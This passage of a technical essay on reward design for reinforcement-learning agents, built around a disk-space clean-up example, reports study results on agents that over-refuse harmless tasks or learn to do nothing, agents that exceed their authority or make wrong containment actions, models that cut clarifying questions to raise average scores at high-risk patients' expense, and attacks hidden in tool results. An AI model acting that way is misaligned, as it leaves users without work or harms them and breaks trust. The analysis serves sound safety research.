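Liang and colleagues object that GDPO still combines the terms into one number before each update. When terms conflict, a single step must then change the model for all of them, and the result may be a compromise that serves none of them well. They regard separate normalisation as another, less visible way of weighting rewards.

Their alternative, PRISM, combines the probabilities that one policy per reward and a negative policy for failures give each possible next token:

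P ∝ P₁^α₁ · P₂^α₂ · … / P₋^γ

P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities from the reward policies, P₋ is the probability from the negative policy, and the exponents set how much weight each probability gets. The α values must add up to γ + 1.

Suppose the disk-space agent can choose between only two commands, deleting at once and backing up. The task policy gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, the option policy 10% and 90%, and the negative policy 90% and 10%. With every exponent at 1, deleting at once scores 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.09 and backing up scores 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 1.8, so the combined agent backs up about 95% of the time.

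Running several complete models would take a lot of memory and computation, so the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. Training the negative policy changes only its own prefix, which keeps bad behaviour out of the shared model. Memory use and computation still grow with the number of policies.

In the science-question tests, PRISM's overall scores for three small models were 62.7, 71.3 and 69.3, compared with 45.0, 63.3 and 68.0 for GDPO. The first model gained the most, and much of its gain came from formatting. On the harder set of questions, its share of correctly formatted answers rose from 26.3% to 81.3%, while its accuracy rose only from 28.4% to 33.0%. PRISM also scored highest among the reinforcement-learning methods in tests of tool calling and of helpfulness and safety.

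These results make policy mixing a promising way to adjust preferences, but they don't show that it would restrain a destructive agent. Each policy still learns from normalised comparisons within a group, so a policy for avoiding data loss would have the same trouble distinguishing a small loss from a huge one. It would also learn nothing from the many groups in which no attempt loses data.

### What to log during training

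A designer can find out which term is driving the updates by recording every term for every attempt before adding them up. Batch averages aren't enough. Wang logged only the averages of the prediction reward and the invalid-action penalty, and so couldn't later calculate how much of the spread each had caused, although the software handled them separately. With the individual values, the calculation for a summed reward is simple:

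share = weight × covariance(term, total) / variance(total)

The covariance measures how much the term and the total rise and fall together. A penalty's weight is negative. The shares in each group add up to 1. In the first table, the task term's share is 9% with a penalty of 2 and slightly below zero with a penalty of 101, from which the designer would see that the task had almost stopped counting. If the algorithm normalises the terms separately, the same formula works with the normalised terms and the weights applied to them afterwards. The designer should also look at individual groups, because a term that is constant in most groups can dominate in the others.

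The share of groups in which every attempt gets the same task score is just as informative, because any update from those groups must come from another term. In Wang's run with groups of eight, the share of groups in which every attempt failed rose from around half to 100% and stayed there as success disappeared. In healthy runs, it fell to about 25%.

The standard deviation is also worth logging, because a very small one suggests that the algorithm is magnifying differences that may mean nothing. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a task's normalised updates is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. If one task has a hundredth of the reward variance of an otherwise similar task, the minimum noise in its updates is 100 times as high.

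These figures need checking against the agent's behaviour. Wang's rule gave a warning only when the agent's choices had become less varied, its prediction accuracy had reached 95%, and its attempts were running to at least 95% of the step limit. On runs that Wang hadn't used to set the thresholds, the rule predicted all three collapses 13 to 73 training steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs. Less varied choices alone were a poor warning, because one healthy agent's choices became much less varied just before its success rate doubled.

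An update can have effects that don't appear even in a complete log of advantages. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that training can make a bad action more likely despite its negative average advantage, because reinforcing a good action also makes similar-looking ones more likely. They demonstrated this spillover in ALFWorld by training on one action for one step and measuring how the probabilities of other actions changed. A designer could run the same test on a duplicate of the disk-space agent by training it for one step on a successful clean-up and checking whether the command that destroyed the only copy has become more likely.

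## Penalising harm without teaching the agent to do nothing

An agent can avoid every penalty by never attempting the task. This inaction trap is most likely early in training, when the agent often breaks rules and rarely succeeds.

Suppose an attempt frees the disk space with probability p, earning 1, and breaks a rule with probability h, at a penalty of K. It earns p − hK on average, while doing nothing earns 0. At K = 0.5, an untrained agent that succeeds 2% of the time and breaks a rule 30% of the time averages 0.02 − 0.15 = −0.13, so it scores higher by doing nothing. With practice, the same agent might succeed 90% of the time, break a rule 5% of the time and average 0.875, but it gets no practice once it stops trying.

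Lowering the penalty may not stop an agent from learning to do nothing in group-relative training. At a 2% success rate, all four attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. Suppose one failed attempt breaks the rules twice, two break them once each, and the fourth does nothing. Their normalised advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, however small the penalty, so the update favours doing nothing.

### A separate channel for bad actions

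In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tried to penalise harm without teaching the agent to do nothing. Their motivating example is an agent that phones companies on a user's behalf. It might settle a bill by calling outside business hours or skipping a bank's identity checks. A reward for settled bills can't discourage this, because the agent can break these rules and still settle the bill.

The method keeps the outcome reward and adds a rule engine, an ordinary program that evaluates each action and the state just before it. The engine subtracts λ from the score of the action's tokens if the action breaks a rule, and adds β if it meets a requirement. For the disk-space agent, deleting a folder without checking for a backup could subtract λ, and making the check could add β. The penalty therefore applies to the command responsible, not to the whole attempt. The software normalises these scores separately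 from the outcome rewards before combining them.

Li and Shi explain the benefit in terms of variance. If O is the outcome reward and Φ is the path score, the total is R = O + βΦ, and its variance within a group is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²·Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O, Φ)

When every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the outcome reward O is constant, so the variance of the total reward is just β²·Var(Φ), and the path score Φ can still train the agent. In a set of file-editing tasks with several stages, 65% of training steps taught the agent nothing with the outcome reward alone, compared with 8% when it also had path scores.

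One argument for using penalties rather than rewards for progress is that a program can usually recognise a bad move more reliably than a good one. Progress can also be too rare to reward. On one software-repair benchmark, two-thirds of the 48 tasks had only one failing test, so partial credit was impossible. In 156 attempts at the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model didn't fix any of the failing tests.

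Bad moves reliably create variance in reward only while they are common. Li and Shi's agents broke rules on nearly every attempt before the penalty was added, but an agent that destroys data once in 10,000 attempts would almost never be penalised. Variance also doesn't determine the direction of an update. The rewards for the four failed attempts above varied a lot, and the update still pushed the agent towards inaction.

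### Four design rules and the evidence for them

Li and Shi's first rule is to penalise specific actions that a program can verify, never a lack of progress. If each unproductive step lowers the score, the agent can score highest by taking no steps.

The second approach is to keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act. In a theorem-proving test of this idea, a 30-billion-parameter model was trained with a penalty for each failed proof step and no reward for finishing. Its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. The model kept working in every run with three other signals, which rewarded valid steps or progress and contained no penalty.

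The third approach is to pair each penalty with a credit for the matching good action. In the theorem-proving test, adding the credit fully rescued one run, but the other two still collapsed. The credit worked better as part of the full recipe, which Li and Shi tested on small system-administration and customer-service tasks. This recipe also includes a few scripted demonstrations of good behaviour and phases out the path scores once the agent follows the rules. Over five runs, it raised the share of attempts without a violation from near zero to almost 100%, while task success stayed high. Versions without the credits or the demonstrations were unreliable.

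The fourth rule is that the agent must be able to discover the good behaviour but not fake it. In one test, writes to a protected file silently failed unless the agent had first read an access file and requested permission. No agent tried that sequence, so no reward could reinforce it, and success stayed at zero until the researchers added one demonstration.

To test the danger of faking, they replaced the rule engine with a copy of the model judging its own conduct. This judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its flags were mistaken. Agents trained on its verdicts averaged 0.94 violations per attempt and never completed the task, while agents trained with the rule engine averaged 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what would result if one run always succeeded and the other two never did. The rule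 engine was clearly better at preventing violations, but its effect on success is much less certain.

Even verifiable rules can teach an agent to do nothing if they have little to do with the task. In simulated airline customer service, Li and Shi used general rules such as confirming before making a risky call, and the agent soon learned to stop making those calls. Rules drawn from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem. They still didn't beat the outcome reward alone, because the hard part was working out which permitted change the customer wanted.

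### What a success rate near zero leaves open

Li and Shi also tested the penalty on TerminalBench, where agents type real commands in disposable containers and a program flags destructive commands. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward.

| Measure | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 0.122 | 0.097 |
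| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

The drop in violations is large compared with the variation between runs, and the agent clearly didn't achieve it by doing nothing. But the data can't establish that the two success rates are equal, as Li and Shi describe them. With five runs each and standard deviations of 0.076 and 0.060, a 95% interval for the effect on success extends from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 8. A 13-point fall would eliminate nearly all of the agent's successes.

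The low success rates also make it impossible to tell whether the penalty would stop a capable agent from using a destructive command when a task needs one. A model that fails about nine tasks in ten may seldom reach the point where deletion is the right next step. The rise in productive actions doesn't show that the agent completes more tasks, either. In a separate software-repair experiment, path scores raised productive actions from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but the agent still repaired essentially nothing. Li and Shi acknowledge the low success rates and call for a test on a much more capable model.

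### Refusal as an action with a price

An agent can also stop openly by refusing, so the reward has to set how many points a refusal adds or subtracts. A refusal should earn less than a careful success, because otherwise the agent has no reason to work, but no less than a reckless attempt, because otherwise it has no reason to stop.

Agarwal and colleagues use a judge model to set the reward for refusing by comparing attempts in pairs. Their agent plans each step, can write out a safety check, and then calls a tool, answers or refuses. Refusing ends the attempt. Each of the four attempts at a task earns 1 point for every comparison it wins and 0.5 for every tie, so a refusal can earn from 0 to 3 points, depending on what the other attempts did.

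This means the designer doesn't have to choose a fixed number, but the agent learns nothing when all its attempts tie. For example, if it refuses a harmless task in all four attempts and the judge calls them equal, each attempt gets 1.5 points. Ties rose during training from about half of all comparisons to three-quarters.

The table shows each model before and after training. The completion figures come from a different benchmark from the others.

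| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 84% → 79% |

Training affected the models differently. Phi-4, which had refused almost half of the harmless tasks, became more useful but slightly more harmful. Qwen3-30B, which already refused nearly all harmful tasks, refused even more of the harmless ones after training. Small differences may be due to chance, since the harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 across six further runs of Qwen2.5-7B. That model's apparent drop in completion is probably also due to chance, because all six runs completed at least 90% of the harmless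 tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues also replaced the comparisons with a judge that labelled each attempt appropriate or inappropriate. Refusals of harmful tasks fell from 87% to 79%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The difference was clearer for attacks hidden in tool results, which succeeded 44% of the time, up from 33%.

Giving agents a way to refuse can change their behaviour a lot, even without training. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks when they had no refusal tool. With the tool and a prompt describing the safety check, they refused over 90% of them, but also began refusing 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks, respectively.

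These harmful tasks were openly malicious requests, so the right response is to refuse them entirely. The disk-space task is a legitimate request that is dangerous only if carried out in certain ways. An agent that refuses the whole task avoids the harm but doesn't help, whereas one that asks a question may still finish it.

### What a question should cost

SafeAct-Env waives its penalty for an irreversible action if the agent asks first, and also gives a small positive reward for asking. Each approval covers only one action. Unless the formula gives no reward for needless requests, an agent can earn more by asking more often, until it runs out of steps.

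Making questions free can have a similar effect. Suppose the disk's owner always answers correctly, as a simulated owner might during training. If h is the risk of losing needed data, K the penalty for losing it and c the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

h > c / K

At K = 20, the cost of the question determines the behaviour as follows.

| Cost of a question | Asks when the risk exceeds | Result |
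|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Asks before almost every deletion |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | Asks about the directory with a 2% risk, but not about obvious rubbish |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | Guesses about the directory with a 2% risk |

The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes this comparison explicitly, estimating how well it would do by acting now and by waiting for an answer, then subtracting the costs. The paper shows that if the agent considers enough possible actions, acting on an answer never has a lower expected value than acting immediately. Without a cost, the agent therefore never has a reason to skip the question.

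The penalty for asking a question does not have to be flat. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which concerns conversations about health misinformation, penalises each question more than the last and warns that an agent that ignores this penalty will ask too many. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) scores navigation agents by reducing the credit for success with every question. If each question had a weight of 0.1, three questions would leave 74% of the credit. Failures score zero however many questions the agent asks, so an agent that expects to fail loses little by asking.

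Even a sensible penalty for asking questions can produce an agent that guesses. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated patients, with a penalty of 0.03 points per question. Because they knew every probability in the simulator, they could calculate the best possible policy, which asked an average of 3.9 questions for diagnosis. The untrained model asked 2.5, and group-relative training on the final reward reduced this to 1.8. Training raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285, but lowered the score on high-risk patients from 0.160 to 0.098.

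Only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the second figure is weak evidence by itself. The same pattern appeared on a medication-refill task with seven high-risk patients, where a model that had first learned from good examples went from asking 2.8 questions to 1.3. Its average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, while its high-risk score fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The penalty for asking questions in the diagnosis task wasn't too high, because the best policy faced the same 0.03 penalty and asked more than twice as many questions. Asking fewer questions was an easy way for the model to raise its average score.

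Murphy and Saenz tried to correct this by adding credit for answers that reduced uncertainty about the patient. They tested different weights for this credit on a task about choosing a dose, where the best policy asked 2.77 questions on average.

| Weight on informative answers | Questions per patient | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
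| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

A useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units, so a weight of roughly 0.03/0.33, or 0.09, offsets the penalty for asking it. A weight of 0.1 produced nearly the right number of questions but lowered the average score, partly because questions had little value in this task. Even perfect questioning could beat the best fixed choice by only 0.075 points. Each row comes from a single run, so the trend in the number of questions is more informative than small differences in score.

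Some questions can go to the agent instead of a person. *SEAM* (2026) paused computer-using agents just before they confirmed an action and asked them whether it should go ahead. Harmful confirmations fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, while completion of harmless tasks fell by less than 3. The check helped most when the warning sign was on the current page, and made almost no difference when the agent had read it several steps earlier.

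### An earlier method for asking near irreversible states

Researchers were training agents to ask for help with irreversible states before language-model agents existed. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) studied simulated robots that could get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. A robot that entered an irreversible state received a lower reward than the worst ordinary one. A classifier estimated the probability that the robot could still recover, and the robot asked a person to reset the scene when that probability fell below 0.5.

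The classifier needed few human labels. Once a robot is stuck, it stays stuck, so a person can find the first irreversible state by checking the middle of a run and repeatedly halving the part that remains. A run of 1,000 steps needs about 10 checks instead of 1,000. On the harder tasks, the robots needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods.

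The robot asks for help when it already seems to be stuck. That works if someone can put the object back on the table, but it is too late for a deleted file with no backup. Before deleting anything, the disk-space agent would have to apply the classifier to the state it expects afterwards. Xie and colleagues also assume that the best policy never needs to enter an irreversible state, so their penalty would discourage a deletion the owner wants.

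### When caution means acting

In some jobs, doing nothing is also dangerous. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates a cyberattack that continues while an agent investigates it. The agent reads logs, alerts and emails, some of which contain instructions planted by the attacker. It can isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account, and it normally has 15 steps. Acting on the wrong target could shut down a healthy service.

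The reward has four parts:

- The agent gains 1 point for each correct detail about the attack and loses 0.5 for each one it leaves unknown.
- It gains 1 point for each correct containment action and loses 0.5 for each wrong one, up to a limit for each category.
- It loses 2 points each time it acts on planted content after reading it.
- It loses 0.1 points per step.

Barnes tested four leading models of the time on 40 incidents and measured excessive action by "blast radius", the average number of wrong containment actions per incident.

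| Model | Reward | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Correct targets contained | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.46 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3 | 3.35 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 2.99 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.76 | 85% | 72% | 85% | 1.15 |

Sonnet 4.5 made mistakes in the fewest incidents but got the lowest reward. It also waited longest before acting, which Barnes suggests reduced its errors. However, its blast radius was barely lower than DeepSeek's, so it tended to take more wrong actions than DeepSeek in the incidents where it made mistakes.

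The way the reward is calculated explains much of this ranking. If a target has probability q of being the right one, containing it earns an average of q − 0.5(1 − q) − 0.1 points, which is positive when q exceeds 40%. Once the agent reaches the limit on penalties, further mistakes lose only the 0.1 points for the step, so containment earns points on average whenever q exceeds 10%. Few companies would want an agent to disconnect a server that is so unlikely to be the right target. Barnes acknowledges that the limit lets agents combine high rewards with operational failure. The reward also has no penalty for letting the attack continue, although an agent that does nothing gives up the points for correct containment.

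The four models hadn't trained on this reward, so it can't have caused their behaviour. Barnes trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model on it, using GDPO. That model acted in 75% of incidents and made a wrong containment in 70%, but contained only 47.5% of the correct targets. Barnes concludes that it learned to act less often but not more accurately. But Barnes compares it with Sonnet 4.5 and reports no scores for the small model before training, so the effect of the reward is unknown.

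### Measures that reveal a bad trade

A harm rate can hide inaction, just as OpenSec's reward hid excessive action. The table gives hypothetical results for five agents on 100 legitimate disk-space tasks, 20 of which require a permanent deletion.

| Agent | Tasks with data loss | Tasks completed | Needless refusals | Questions per task | Deletion tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 of 20 |
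| Refuses every permanent deletion | 0 | 76 | 20 | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Asks before every command | 0 | 90 | 0 | 12 | 18 of 20 |
| Deletes at once | 2 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 19 of 20 |
| Backs up, and asks when unsure | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0.2 | 18 of 20 |

Four of the five agents have a harm rate of zero. The designer can identify the agent that refuses everything by its completion rate, and the one that never stops asking by its number of questions. The agent that refuses every permanent deletion could seem reasonably good unless the designer looks specifically at tasks that need a deletion.

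Harm and completion are most informative when measured on the same runs. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) counts a run as a "safe completion" only if the agent finishes the task without exceeding its authority, which happened in 74.6% of runs. In a subset of cases that agents attempted three times, 75.7% of individual runs were safe completions, but only 63.6% of cases met the stricter test of three safe completions out of three.

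In the same benchmark, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevents harm, since cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. In 68.4% of the runs with both a question and an overstep, the agent asked only after its first overstep.

An agent may also have a lower harm rate only because it acts less. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents often vague instructions for tasks such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. An agent using DeepSeek-v4 acted on the wrong thing or went too far in 46.3% of runs, compared with 27.0% for Claude Code using Haiku 4.5. But when they acted, both agents succeeded safely about 44% of the time, so the Haiku agent caused less damage because it acted less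 often, not because it chose better. However, it asked a question in 44.5% of runs, compared with 1.7% for the DeepSeek agent, and asking was often the right response to an instruction that didn't identify its target.

To identify needless refusals, designers need tasks on which people agree the agent should proceed. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared ten models with the majority view of three human annotators on mostly everyday actions, such as deleting a file or moving a meeting. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where the majority would have stopped, and held back in 19.4% of the cases where the majority would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%. Pochampally advises against merging such measures into one score, because models that do well on one often do badly on another.

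The test also has to make the agent act, not just judge proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of cases when judging a proposed action, but in only 4.2% when it had to do the task with tools. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but all ten models chose to ask less often when they acted.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of whether they were worth asking. *HAS-Bench* (2026) therefore grades each request for permission. Requests about high-stakes, irreversible or ambiguous actions get the top mark, and requests about trivial ones get zero. *LHAW* (2026) flags agents that repeat a question, ask for something the task already states, or ask three or more questions with little improvement.

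Tasks that require an irreversible step need their own test, with instructions that state exactly what to delete. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes when the instruction named a unique target, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. An average over both kinds of instruction would not distinguish an agent that wrongly refuses a clear order from one that rightly hesitates over an unclear one. Wrongful refusals are common, and Pochampally cites the AgentBoundary benchmark, in which models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky.
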